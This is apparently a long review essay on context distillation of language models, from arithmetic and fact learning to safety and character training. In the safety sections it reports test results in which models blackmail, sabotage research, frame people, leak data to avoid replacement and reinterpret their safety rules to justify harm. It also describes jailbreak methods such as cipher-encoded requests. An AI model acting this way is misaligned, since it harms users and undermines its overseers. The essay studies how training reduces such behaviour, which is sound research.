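The student was tested on 10,000 sums it hadn't seen, and there are about 8 × 10¹⁵ pairs of eight-digit numbers, so it can't have memorized the answers. A student can therefore learn a general procedure from answers alone. But addition suits this design unusually well, because every sum needs the same procedure, so each training answer is practice for all the others. The consequences of a bridge closure have less in common, so learning to warn passengers about Bus 12 is poor practice for estimating a taxi fare.

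The gains were much smaller with TK-Instruct, a model with 11 billion weights that the team had trained to follow instructions. The student's accuracy on eight-digit sums without a scratchpad rose only from 1% to 17%, although its teacher scored 97% with one. On simple word problems, such as how many turkeys two people have altogether, the student improved from 17% to 30% without having practised on any. This is real transfer, but such problems are closer to rewordings of a sum than to implications of one. TK-Instruct couldn't learn scratchpad addition from a few examples in its prompt, so the team fine-tuned the teacher on 500 worked sums and started the student from the original weights. Context distillation doesn't normally give the teacher this advantage. The student's low score may therefore reflect a lack of ability as much as a failure to learn from the teacher.

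### Explanations, examples and false facts

For contexts other than scratchpads, Snell and colleagues generally trained the student on the teacher's whole output. One such context was a set of explanations of why sample answers to a task were right or wrong. Across ten tasks, students tended to gain more where the explanations had helped the teacher more (a correlation of 0.75), though on some tasks they gained nothing.

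Another context was a few examples from SPIDER, a test of turning English questions into database queries. A third was a false statement from CounterFact, with an instruction to leave unrelated facts unchanged. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Context | What the test measured | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four example queries | Correct queries | 0.3 | 22.1 | 27.7 |
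| Eight example queries | Correct queries | 0.3 | 27.9 | 28.2 |
| A false statement | Preferring the new answer when the question is reworded | 34 | 79 | 73 |
| A false statement | Preferring the true answer about neighbouring facts | 80 | 48 | 58 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same example queries gave 13.4% with four examples and 18.9% with eight, so the model learned more from training on its own behaviour with the examples in its prompt than from training on the examples themselves.

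Unlike the later CounterFact experiment with GPT2-XL, this one includes the teacher's own scores. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 32 points after distillation, and the teacher's score was already 22 points below the original model's. Most of the drop therefore came from the teacher, which applied the false statement too widely. GPT-3, a larger model, scored 75% on the neighbouring facts with the same prompt, which suggests that a better teacher would have caused a smaller drop. However, the test covered only 34 facts.

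Snell and colleagues also combined contexts. Some database descriptions were so long that only four of the eight examples fitted in a prompt, so they gave the teacher a different random four each time and trained one student on all the results. With four examples still in its prompt, the student improved from 14.2% to 16.2%. They also used the task numbers described earlier to test distilling one context after another. After the numbers changed, the better student scored 70%, compared with 49% before any distillation and 81% for the teacher with written instructions. A later context can therefore overwrite an earlier one, which a town would need if Alder Bridge reopened. None of these experiments tested whether the student could draw a conclusion that needed two contexts at once.

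### Keeping the reasoning and deleting the policy

OpenAI used the second design to train its o-series models to follow safety policies, and described it in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). These models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes this method as the first to produce detailed reasoning about safety rules through context distillation.

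OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. The supervised stage then works like this:

1. The developer puts the policy that is relevant to a request in the model's system prompt. A request about weapons, for example, would come with the policy on weapons.
2. The model reasons about the request and answers it. Its reasoning refers to the policy.
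3. A reward model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the developer filters out the poor ones.
4. The developer deletes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer.

The student trains on reasoning that contains the policy's content, but its prompt no longer includes the policy, so it has to produce that content from its weights. It also has to recall the right policy, since nobody has selected one for it. OpenAI contrasts this with RLHF and with earlier methods that used written principles only to label answers as good or bad. A model trained with those methods has to work out the rules from the labels.

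The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is no longer context distillation. The model answers new requests without the policy, and a reward model that is given the policy scores the answers. Because the model has no teacher's text to copy, it can be rewarded for applying the policy better than the teacher did, which isn't possible in the supervised stage.

OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers, and that it also refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in training. But the finished models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show how much either stage contributed. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi adds that people had designed the attacks against models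 without this training. Attacks aimed at the reasoning itself might work better.

One of OpenAI's examples shows why written reasoning could help with an unfamiliar request. A user asks for a payment method that the police can't trace, but writes the request in ROT13, a simple code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. Decoding turns a strange string of letters into an ordinary request that the policy covers. A model that had only learned to refuse certain kinds of wording would have had nothing to recognize. (Whether this counts as transfer depends on whether the training requests included coded ones.)

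### What each student learns about the bridge

Suppose the teacher has the closure notice in its prompt and a passenger asks about Bus 12. The teacher writes: "Bus 12 goes over Alder Bridge. Alder Bridge has been closed since 3 March. So the bus has probably stopped running or changed its route."

An answer-only student trains on the last part. The update makes a warning more likely when someone asks about Bus 12. It may store the closure, but it could equally store a link between this bus and this warning, like the toy student that relied entirely on its "wording" factor.

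A student trained on the whole text learns something different from one trained only on the answer, because most of its loss comes from different words. If the teacher gives "stopped" a probability of 0.9 and an answer-only student, whose context doesn't mention the closure, gives it 0.2, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is −0.7. The student trained on the whole text reaches "stopped" after the sentence about the closure. It can already reason about closed bridges, so it might give the word 0.85, which makes the slope only −0.05. Its large updates come earlier, at the words "closed since 3 March", which it couldn't have predicted. It therefore mostly learns to recall the closure, and uses abilities it already had to make the inference.

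This is the contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues described, except that here the student has to write the fact itself, so the training covers it.

Recall of this kind should help with questions outside the training set. If a hundred training answers about buses, ambulances and deliveries all mention the closure, a student trained on the reasoning practises stating that fact a hundred times, whereas an answer-only student sees a hundred different conclusions. Writing out the reasoning can also make a question about an implication more like a direct question about the bridge. If the first student is later asked for the taxi fare from the station to the hospital, it might write that the usual road crosses Alder Bridge, and the bridge's name would then help it recall the closure.

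The student can still fail to recall the closure or fail to apply it. If it recalls the closure 80% of the time and then applies it correctly 90% of the time, it gives the right answer in about 72% of cases. It also needs to write out its reasoning before it answers, so a developer who asks for an immediate answer removes the step that the training taught. And if every training question needed the closure, the student may start mentioning it to people whose journey doesn't go near the river.

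The two designs are the ends of a range. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar (2026) withheld varying amounts of the reasoning from the student, from none to all of it. The models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, generalized well to unfamiliar problems of the kinds they had trained on, mathematics and graph colouring (assigning colours so that no two connected points match). Like addition, these tasks benefit from a general procedure and don't require new facts.

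A student can also largely stop reasoning even when no reasoning was removed from its training text. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) studied teachers whose prompts contained earlier attempts at a problem. When those attempts included the model's own reasoning, the student's reasoning grew longer during training and its accuracy was highest. When the attempts left that reasoning out, the student's reasoning shrank almost to nothing.

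### Does training on the reasoning help in new cases?

The most direct evidence comes from safety training, where the new cases are unfamiliar attacks or situations. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) first trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models on direct refusals of harmful requests, without any reasoning. Even with only 800 harmful requests in the training data, the models reliably refused plainly worded requests, but they often complied when requests were in the past tense, written in a cipher or backed by persuasive arguments.

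The models could still refuse in those cases. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 128 answers to each request and counted an attack as a failure if at least one answer was safe. By this measure, the success rate of the unfamiliar attacks fell by an average of 60%. They conclude that the models had enough knowledge about safety but didn't reliably use it. But the measure is very lenient, because a model that answers safely only 5% of the time has a more than 99% chance of giving at least one safe answer in 128 tries. A model can also occasionally refuse a request without understanding why it is harmful.

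An alternative to training on direct refusals is to put guidelines in a teacher's prompt, such as advice to consider what the user intends, and have the teacher reason step by step before refusing. The researchers keep the answers that follow the guidelines and train the student on the reasoning and refusal, with the guidelines removed. The resulting models resisted unfamiliar attacks much better than those trained on direct refusals. Because the guidelines mostly describe how to think about a request, this is evidence that a student can absorb a way of reasoning, but weaker evidence about whether it can absorb a new fact.

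Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, held the actions fixed and changed the explanations. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations, in which the assistant always behaved well, reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an extra system prompt describing an assistant that thinks carefully about its role and opposes deception. They removed this prompt before training. The assistant also behaved well in the new transcripts, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

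The "reasoning" here was the explanation in the assistant's visible answer, because the team had turned off the model's separate thinking. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of these explanations, since the extra prompt may have changed the answers in other ways. Training on the better transcripts with their explanations removed would show how much the explanations mattered. The training situations also resembled the tests, so the drop to 3% is not by itself evidence of wide generalization.

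*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested less familiar cases, using only a supervised stage modelled on OpenAI's. It trained models on short conversations with reasoning, then tested them in scenarios where they managed a company's email, discovered that they might be replaced, and could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The share of harmful actions fell from 68% to 48% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 14% for Qwen3-32B. Supervised training on reasoning can therefore carry over to quite different situations, but how far varies a lot between models. With much more training data (up to 80,000 examples), Qwen3-32B's rate came close to zero.

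They also found that both Qwen models did better when trained first on documents discussing their policy, and then on conversations without reasoning, than when trained only on conversations with reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore one way to get a policy's content into the weights, but perhaps not the best. The reasoning may not have to be long either. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which simple reasoning gave comparable safety.

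There is less evidence about transfer across languages. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an experiment that trained three open models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini, without the reasoning, to about 28,000 prompts in several languages. Jailbreak success rates rose for all three models, by up to 16.6 percentage points, and the effect on languages absent from the training data depended on the model. In a small experiment, BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* compared training on English reasoning with training on the same reasoning translated into other languages. The translated version often did better, even on English tests, which would be surprising if the model had only learned an English refusal template. Neither experiment trained matched students with and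 without reasoning and then tested them on an unseen language.

### When the reasoning doesn't decide the answer

A student model may produce the right reasoning and then give an answer that doesn't follow from it. Wang and colleagues' guidelines had the model rate the safety of each step of its reasoning from 0 to 1. In early experiments, it reliably wrote the reflections and scores but sometimes failed to refuse, apparently because it didn't take its own scores into account. They had to add an explicit instruction to base the final answer on the scores.

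The training objective allows this. For a question x, reasoning r and answer a, the student learns to raise

log p(r | x) + log p(a | x, r).

The second term rewards predicting the answer correctly from the question and the reasoning together, whichever of the two the student relies on. If every harmful request in the training data ends in a refusal, the student can predict the refusal from the request without using the reasoning. It could likewise learn to predict the Bus 12 warning from the passenger's question alone. One can test this by changing the student's reasoning so that Alder Bridge has reopened, then letting the student finish. If it still warns the passenger, the closure in its reasoning didn't produce the warning.

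*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that models trained to reason about a policy can keep unsafe behaviour from the base model even though they have learned the reasoning patterns.

In other cases the reasoning leads to the answer but misapplies the policy. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that policies written only as detailed rules can make a model too strict or brittle. Li and colleagues found a worse problem, in which models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify harmful actions. With a rules-only policy, the rate of such misuse was 20% for Qwen2.5 and 6% for Qwen3. Adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12% and 2%, and explaining the purpose of each rule reduced it to 2% and 0%. These models could recall their rules well enough to use them in their reasoning, so better recall alone would not have fixed the problem.

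## Training on the teacher's outputs or on the student's own

In nearly all the experiments so far, the student trained off-policy, which means it learned from text generated by another source, usually the teacher. In on-policy training, the student generates its own answer to each question without the context. The teacher then processes that answer with the context in its prompt, and the training compares the two models' next-token probabilities at every position.

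The direction of the KL divergence is a separate choice from whose text the student trains on. Forward KL, D_KL(teacher ‖ student), weights errors by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL, D_KL(student ‖ teacher), weights them by the student's. Of the four possible combinations, developers mostly use teacher-written text with forward KL and student-written text with reverse KL. Many papers call the second combination "on-policy distillation" and compare it with the first, so their results can't show which of the two changes mattered. In 2026, several groups came to opposite conclusions about whether on-policy distillation can teach a model new facts. Separating the two choices resolves most of the disagreement.

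### Exposure bias

A student that trains on the teacher's text practises continuing the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Suppose the teacher's answers about Bus 12 all begin "Bus 12 isn't running". If the student instead begins "Bus 12 leaves every ten minutes", its training never covered how to continue, and it may go on to give the passenger a full timetable. Long answers allow more of these mistakes, and each one takes the student further from the text it practised on.

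In on-policy training, the student makes the slip while it is being trained. The teacher, with the closure notice in its prompt, may then give a high probability to "but" after "ten minutes", and the student learns to correct itself. Training on the student's own text may also disturb unrelated abilities less, because that text is close to what it would have written anyway.

The usual argument for reverse KL is that the student may be too weak to copy the teacher's whole distribution. Forward KL penalizes the student for giving little probability to anything the teacher might write. Ye and colleagues argue that this leads a weak student to spread its probability too widely and make things up. Reverse KL lets it concentrate on a few answers to which the teacher gives high probability. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of on-policy self-distillation, describes an early comparison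 on translation, summarization and arithmetic in which reverse KL gave the best performance and the least varied output.

### Learning an unlikely name

Suppose the notice about Alder Bridge adds that a ferry called *Osprey* will carry foot passengers. When someone asks for the ferry's name, the teacher gives "Osprey" a probability of 0.99, while the student, which has no information about the ferry, gives it 0.0001.

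Write p_a for the student's probability of token a, q_a for the teacher's, and z_a for the student's raw score for that token, also called its logit. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

p_a = exp(z_a) / Σ_c exp(z_c).

Taking logarithms gives log p_b = z_b − log Σ_c exp(z_c). The derivative of log p_b with respect to z_a is therefore 1[a=b] − p_a, where 1[a=b] is 1 if a and b are the same token and 0 otherwise. In the forward KL divergence, only the term −Σ_b q_b log p_b depends on the student, so

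∂D_KL(q ‖ p)/∂z_a = −Σ_b q_b (1[a=b] − p_a) = p_a − q_a.

This is the slope used in the earlier examples. For "Osprey" it is 0.0001 − 0.99, or about −0.99.

For reverse KL, let R = Σ_b p_b log(p_b/q_b). The derivative of p_b with respect to z_a is p_b(1[a=b] − p_a), so

∂R/∂z_a = Σ_b p_b (1[a=b] − p_a)(log(p_b/q_b) + 1) = p_a [log(p_a/q_a) − R].

If both models divide the remaining probability among other names in the same proportions, then R = 0.0001 × log(0.0001/0.99) + 0.9999 × log(0.9999/0.01), or about 4.60. Since log(0.0001/0.99) is about −9.20, the slope is 0.0001 × (−9.20 − 4.60), or about −0.0014, which is roughly 700 times weaker than under forward KL. The slope is this small because it is multiplied by p_a, so the push towards a token is tiny whenever the student gives that token a very low probability.

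The difference is small for answers to which the student already assigns a reasonable probability. In the route example, the student gave "tunnel" a probability of 0.2, and the slope is −0.70 under forward KL and −0.57 under reverse KL.

Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, give the same derivation and stress that it concerns speed. Forward and reverse KL have the same optimum, so reverse KL could eventually reach it. The ratio of 700 doesn't translate directly into training steps, because common optimizers rescale the gradients. But within one batch, the gradient for "Osprey" is still combined with much larger gradients from other tokens.

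### Instructions and lessons

Ye and colleagues compared their method, On-Policy Context Distillation, which uses student-written text and reverse KL, with training on teacher-written text and forward KL. They tested both on the earlier medical system prompt, the earlier safety system prompt (for judging whether a statement is harmful), and lists of lessons that a model had drawn from its own attempts at problems, for example that modular arithmetic often reveals repeating patterns. The table gives accuracy in percent. Frozen Lake and Sokoban are small text-based puzzle games.

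| Context | Model | No context | Context in the prompt | Teacher's text, forward KL | Student's text, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
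| Safety prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Lessons, mathematics | Qwen3 8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Lessons, Frozen Lake | Qwen3 1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Lessons, Sokoban | Qwen3 4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

The on-policy students did better in eight of the nine comparisons, usually by a few points. With 500 test questions per system prompt and 128 test games, any one gap of that size could easily be chance, so the consistency across comparisons is more convincing. For the lessons, Ye and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy, which inflates every trained student's score.

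Every trained student also beat the original model when the original had the context in its prompt, so the students learned something besides the context. Ye and colleagues point out that the students were trained on questions that the original model never had.

The paper's out-of-distribution check measures whether training damaged other abilities, so it tests specificity rather than inference. Before training on randomly chosen Frozen Lake lessons, the student scored 67.3% on IF-Eval, an instruction-following test. It scored 67.1% after on-policy training and 65.1% after off-policy training. In another experiment, a 3-billion-parameter student learned the safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The on-policy student kept its accuracy on medical questions and finished about 4 points above the off-policy student.

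The students could have written most of what each of these contexts contained. A model trained on a lot of mathematics already gives "modulo" a reasonable probability in the right places. The contexts mostly changed which familiar approach the model took, and the gradient under reverse KL is strong enough for that. The method has another weakness with a name like *Osprey*. To save computation, it sums the divergence over only the student's 256 most likely tokens, so a sufficiently unlikely name contributes no term to the loss.

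### Facts from recent articles

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports very good results from teaching facts with student-written text. The researchers used their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), to teach Qwen2.5-7B the content of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about the articles. The student wrote its own answer to each question without seeing the article or GPT-5's answer, while the teacher had both in its prompt.

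The table gives accuracy in percent. An answer to a direct question counts as correct only if every detail is right. Indirect questions, such as "Which countries required international humanitarian aid in 2025?", depend on the articles but don't refer to them.

| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 |
| Training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-5's answers | 80 | 80 |
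| SDFT | 89 | 98 |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

The indirect questions resemble the one about Bus 12, because the student must bring up the earthquake or typhoon unprompted. A score of 98% is strong evidence that the student can use the facts outside the questions it practised on. But these questions were probably easier than the direct ones, since the untrained model also did better on them when given the right article. GPT-5 wrote about a hundred questions per article, and some may have asked about international aid directly.

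The comparison with fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of student-written text, because the fine-tuned student copied GPT-5's wording, while the SDFT student learned from the full probabilities of a teacher with nearly the same weights. Shenfeld and colleagues did compare on-policy and off-policy training with the same teacher, and on-policy training did better, but they used a tool-use task rather than the articles.

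When the reference answer was removed from the teacher's prompt, leaving only the article as in ordinary context distillation, the student's accuracy on direct questions fell from 89% to 75%, below the 80% from plain fine-tuning. The student that scored 98% on indirect questions was trained with both the article and the answer in the teacher's prompt, so that score doesn't show how well the article alone would have worked.

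Shenfeld and colleagues derive SDFT with reverse KL but report that forward KL performed best in practice. The algorithm in their appendix still uses the reverse-KL gradient, so it is not entirely clear which runs used which. If the article experiment used forward KL, the student trained on its own outputs without reverse KL's weak gradient for names to which the student assigned low probability.

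The student also sometimes began answers with "Based on the text...", a phrase it copied from its teacher, even though it had no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

### Facts and skills taught separately

Tang and Yang (October 2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*. They used artificial tasks to control what each model knew. Each "fact" was a lookup table that assigned a random digit to each of the 100 possible pairs of digits. To apply a table to two four-digit numbers, the model looked up the pair of digits at each position. Because the entries were random, a model couldn't work out one from the others.

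The "skill" was combining lookups in the right order. In a chain, such as ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d, each step uses the previous result. In a branching tree, such as (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), the model has to remember the result of one branch while it works on the other, then combine the two. The initial student knew 20 tables and could follow chains, but it didn't know five other tables and almost always failed on trees.

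Tang and Yang made the teachers in this experiment by fine-tuning one copy of the student on the five new tables and another on trees. No teacher had a table in its prompt, so the results are about on-policy distillation in general and apply to context distillation only by analogy.

When trained with reverse KL on text the students wrote, students of the tree teacher solved 79.10% of trees with structures that neither teacher nor student had practised on, averaged over four models. A control group whose teacher had no new skill solved 0.72%. Students of the fact teacher answered only 13.12% of single questions about the new tables, and 0.54% of seven-step chains that used new tables at every step.

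Switching from reverse to forward KL while still training on student-written text restored much of the missing knowledge. Accuracy on the new tables rose from 10.95% to 54.10% for Qwen3-4B and from 32.95% to 94.10% for Gemma-2-2B. Forward KL on teacher-written text gave almost the same scores, 54.05% and 93.00%. For trees, student-written text generally helped under both KL directions, so practice on its own text seemed to improve the student's ability to combine steps.

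The scoring makes the failure on facts look more complete than it was. Each answer needs four lookups, and one wrong digit makes it wrong. A student that knew 58% of a table's entries would get all four digits right only about 11% of the time, close to Qwen3-4B's score with reverse KL. By the same calculation, a student that scored 54% would know about 86% of the entries. Tang and Yang print one wrong answer, 0135 in place of 8135, that has three of the four digits correct. The very low score on chains is also weak evidence about whether the student can combine new facts, because a chain has seven such steps and one wrong lookup in any of them makes it wrong. In the printed example, the student followed the chain's format perfectly but filled in wrong values.

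Tang and Yang attribute the failure to the negligible probability that the student gives to a fact it doesn't know. This explains names well but digits less well, because they observe that their students ended up spreading probability over several candidate digits on the new tables. If a student gave each of the ten digits 0.1 and the teacher gave the right one 0.99, the slope on the right digit's score would be −0.89 under forward KL and still about −0.61 under reverse KL. The training budget may explain some of the remaining failure, since a slower method scores lower when training stops at a fixed point.

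A test on real questions supports the main result without these complications. Tang and Yang fine-tuned a teacher model on 809 questions and answers about events of 2026, and it then answered 84.55% of the questions correctly. A student trained with reverse KL on its own answers to the same questions fell from 11.25% to 9.64%. By contrast, a student of a mathematics teacher model improved from 17.41% to 23.88% on new competition problems.

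Mixed losses can help with facts, depending on where the forward KL applies. ToDi blends forward and reverse KL separately for each token in the vocabulary, and it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on new tables to 64.3%. Another method, which adds forward KL only at positions where the teacher's predictions are uncertain, reached 13.7%. The teacher predicts facts it has learned with high confidence, so this method omits forward KL at the positions where it would help the student most.

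### Answers the student never reaches

In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used teachers prompted with a hint, which the model wrote after comparing its own attempt at a mathematics problem with a reference solution. Before training, they had each student try every problem 128 times and sorted the problems into groups by success rate. They then trained on 100 problems from each group.

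On problems that the student already solved more than 60% of the time, student-written text worked better than teacher-written text. Its advantage disappeared at lower success rates. On problems that the student never solved in 128 attempts, students trained on the teacher's text improved substantially, while students trained on their own barely improved, although the hints clearly helped the teacher. The same gap appeared on 100 other unsolved problems that the students hadn't trained on. (On easier problems, gains from on-policy training don't always come from the hint's content, since Hao and colleagues got similar gains by distilling a generic instruction to be brief.)

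Their second experiment suggests why. They invented facts such as "Sne's coach is Cour", with answers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. Students trained on the teacher's text learned answers of every length quickly. Students trained on their own text learned the 4-token answers first, then the 8-token ones, and so on, and the 32-token answers were still behind after 200 passes through the data.

Suppose the ferry's full name is *Osprey Queen*. A student that gives "Osprey" a probability of 0.0001 will write it about once in 10,000 attempts. In the other attempts it writes something like "The ferry is called Alder", and training covers what comes after "Alder". Training on the student's own outputs can't teach it to put "Queen" after "Osprey" until it starts writing "Osprey", so it has to learn the words of the name in order. The teacher's text contains the whole name from the start, so every token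 provides a training signal in the same update.

Hao and colleagues used reverse KL for the on-policy students, so the weak gradient may have caused part of the delay. Cho and colleagues separated the two causes by giving a prompted teacher a list of 64 random codes and training students on teacher-written or student-written text, with forward or reverse KL. Reverse KL did badly with either kind of text, even on fairly short codes. With forward KL, the teacher's text worked at every length, but the student's text failed on codes longer than a few dozen tokens. They also compared codes of 23 and 64 tokens to which the untrained model assigned the same low total probability. Students trained with forward KL on student-written text learned the shorter codes but not the longer ones, so length matters even when total probability is the same.

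Hao and colleagues' remedy, Localized Context Distillation, has the model find the part of its own attempt that went wrong and write a hint about it. The teacher, with the hint in its prompt, rewrites only that part, continuing from the student's preceding text, and the student trains on the rewritten part. On eight mathematics tests, this raised Qwen3-8B's average from 31.8% to 48.0%, compared with 42.4% for Ye and colleagues' method. Letting the teacher rewrite everything from the error onward worked less well.

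### Which differences explain the results

Cho and colleagues found the same pattern as Tang and Yang, but with prompted teachers and real documents, so Tang and Yang's use of trained teachers is probably not the main reason for their result. Cho and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 20 biomedical articles, one student per article, and scored each student's ranked lists of answers. A correct answer scores 1 in first place, 1/2 in second place, and so on.

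| Who wrote the training text | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.324 | 0.450 |
| Teacher | 0.310 | 0.464 |

The untrained model scored 0.151 without the article and 0.748 with it. Switching to forward KL therefore made a large difference, while changing the writer made very little. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar comparison on a smaller model. Forward KL gave 38.0% on recent news, compared with 11.0% for reverse KL. The gap was smaller on a tool-use task that the model could already partly do, at 66.3% against 55.7%.

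The KL direction can therefore explain much of why SDFT succeeded with facts and Tang and Yang failed, if SDFT's article experiment did use forward KL. SDFT's teacher also had the reference answer in its prompt, and the facts in Wikipedia articles are rarely as hard to guess as a random code. Ye and colleagues could succeed with reverse KL because their contexts called for behaviour that the students already sometimes produced.

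In Cho and colleagues' table, the teacher generated new text at every training step. In many off-policy experiments, the teacher generates its answers once and they are reused, whereas an on-policy student always generates new ones. With a fixed set of teacher answers and forward KL, the score was 0.399, below the 0.450 for student-written text. Some of the reported advantage of on-policy training may therefore come from training on more varied text rather than from the student having written it.

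The length of training also affects which method looks better. Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, repeated some of SDFT's tasks with forward KL throughout. On the Wikipedia articles, students reached 78% accuracy with about a fifth as much training text when the teacher wrote it, but students that wrote their own text ended up more accurate. These students probably started slowly because, without the article, they soon drifted into generic sentences, and the teacher, continuing from those sentences, mostly agreed with them about what came next. On chemistry questions, the average divergence between teacher and student was 3.3 times as high in the first quarter of a student-written answer as in the last quarter.

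Talaei and colleagues' results also support the claim that student-written text does less damage to other abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the chemistry questions and measured its average on six general tests. Forward KL training on the teacher's text lowered the average from 66.0 to 59.3, and on the student's text to 61.5, so most of the damage remained. Their method, in which the student writes and the teacher supplies the next token wherever the two disagree strongly, lowered the average only to 64.6 and gave the best chemistry score.

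Cho and colleagues' method works similarly, but also adjusts the loss. At each token it computes the forward KL divergence κ and sets a gate

g = 1 − exp(−κ/τ),

where τ is a constant. The next token comes from the teacher with probability g and otherwise from the student, and the loss is g times the forward KL plus 1 − g times the reverse KL. With τ = 3, the gate would be about 0.95 at "Osprey", 0.32 at "tunnel" and close to zero at words on which the models agree. On the biomedical articles, a version in which the teacher supplied only 2% to 3% of the probability for choosing tokens already raised the score from 0.324 to 0.444. The best setting reached 0.486, which is still only 56% of the benefit of having the article in the prompt.

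Most of these tests measure recall of new facts, but the gradients suggest how a student might learn their implications. Suppose a student without the notice writes its own reasoning about Bus 12 and gets as far as "Alder Bridge is". It gives "closed" a probability of 0.2, so either KL direction would teach it to write "closed" there, where its reasoning needs the fact. It could then learn to warn passengers about the bus and still be unable to name the ferry. Shenfeld and colleagues' indirect questions come closest to testing this, but for only one combination of text and loss. Asking the same questions of students trained with each of the four combinations would show whether training on its own text makes a student better at using new facts, or only at using those it could already partly predict.

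## Distilled character descriptions in situations the training left out

A ferry's name is new to a student model, but the model has already learned from pretraining what a sarcastic or cautious person is like. A character description is useful mainly for cases that nobody listed. If a constitution describes a cautious assistant, the student should turn down a reckless bet that neither the constitution nor the training questions mention. The 2021 assistant prompt also described a character, but most of the tests of it measured manner. Projects from 2025 and 2026 come closer to testing decisions.

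### Eleven characters, trained in two stages

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the first open recipe for training a model to have a given character. It uses eleven constitutions, each describing a character in about ten first-person statements. The characters include a sarcastic, a poetic and a loving assistant, and a misaligned one that hides harmful intentions behind helpful-sounding advice. One statement for the humorous character is that it finds ways to bring levity even to serious subjects. The student models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B.

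In the distillation stage, the teacher, a stronger model called GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of questions with the constitution in its system prompt. The student answers the same questions without it. Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of the teacher's answer, which is always the preferred one, relative to the student's. Some of the questions come from a general dataset, and others were written to bring out particular traits. The teacher reasons in writing before it answers, but the student trains only on the answers. Because the teacher is a different model, the student may also pick up GLM habits unrelated to the constitution.

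In the later stage, which Maiya and colleagues call introspection, the distilled student writes text and then trains on it. It gives 10,000 answers to ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The student has the constitution in its system prompt while it writes, and the researchers remove the constitution before training, so this stage is also a form of context distillation, with the student as its own teacher. One of the biographies lists "eight guiding principles" that restate the constitution, so the student trains on the description as well as on behaviour that fits it.

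### Attempts to break the character

Maiya and colleagues tested how reliably models kept their characters when told to drop them. They trained a classifier to recognize which of the eleven characters an answer expressed, then had the models answer 500 chat questions with an extra instruction, such as to stop role-playing and respond naturally. Models that only had a constitution in their prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Distilled students kept their characters more reliably, and students that had also gone through the later stage were more reliable still.

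In another test, the original model gave the first answer in its usual manner, and the student then had to continue when the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every character correctly, was 0.79 for the distilled Llama student, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After the later stage, the scores rose to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. An AI judge also found the fully trained students' answers more coherent than the distilled students' answers in 75% to 88% of comparisons.

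Training had therefore changed the models' default character, but these tests give little evidence of what the models would decide. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the Llama students refuse in every character the paper illustrates, and only the way they refuse changes.

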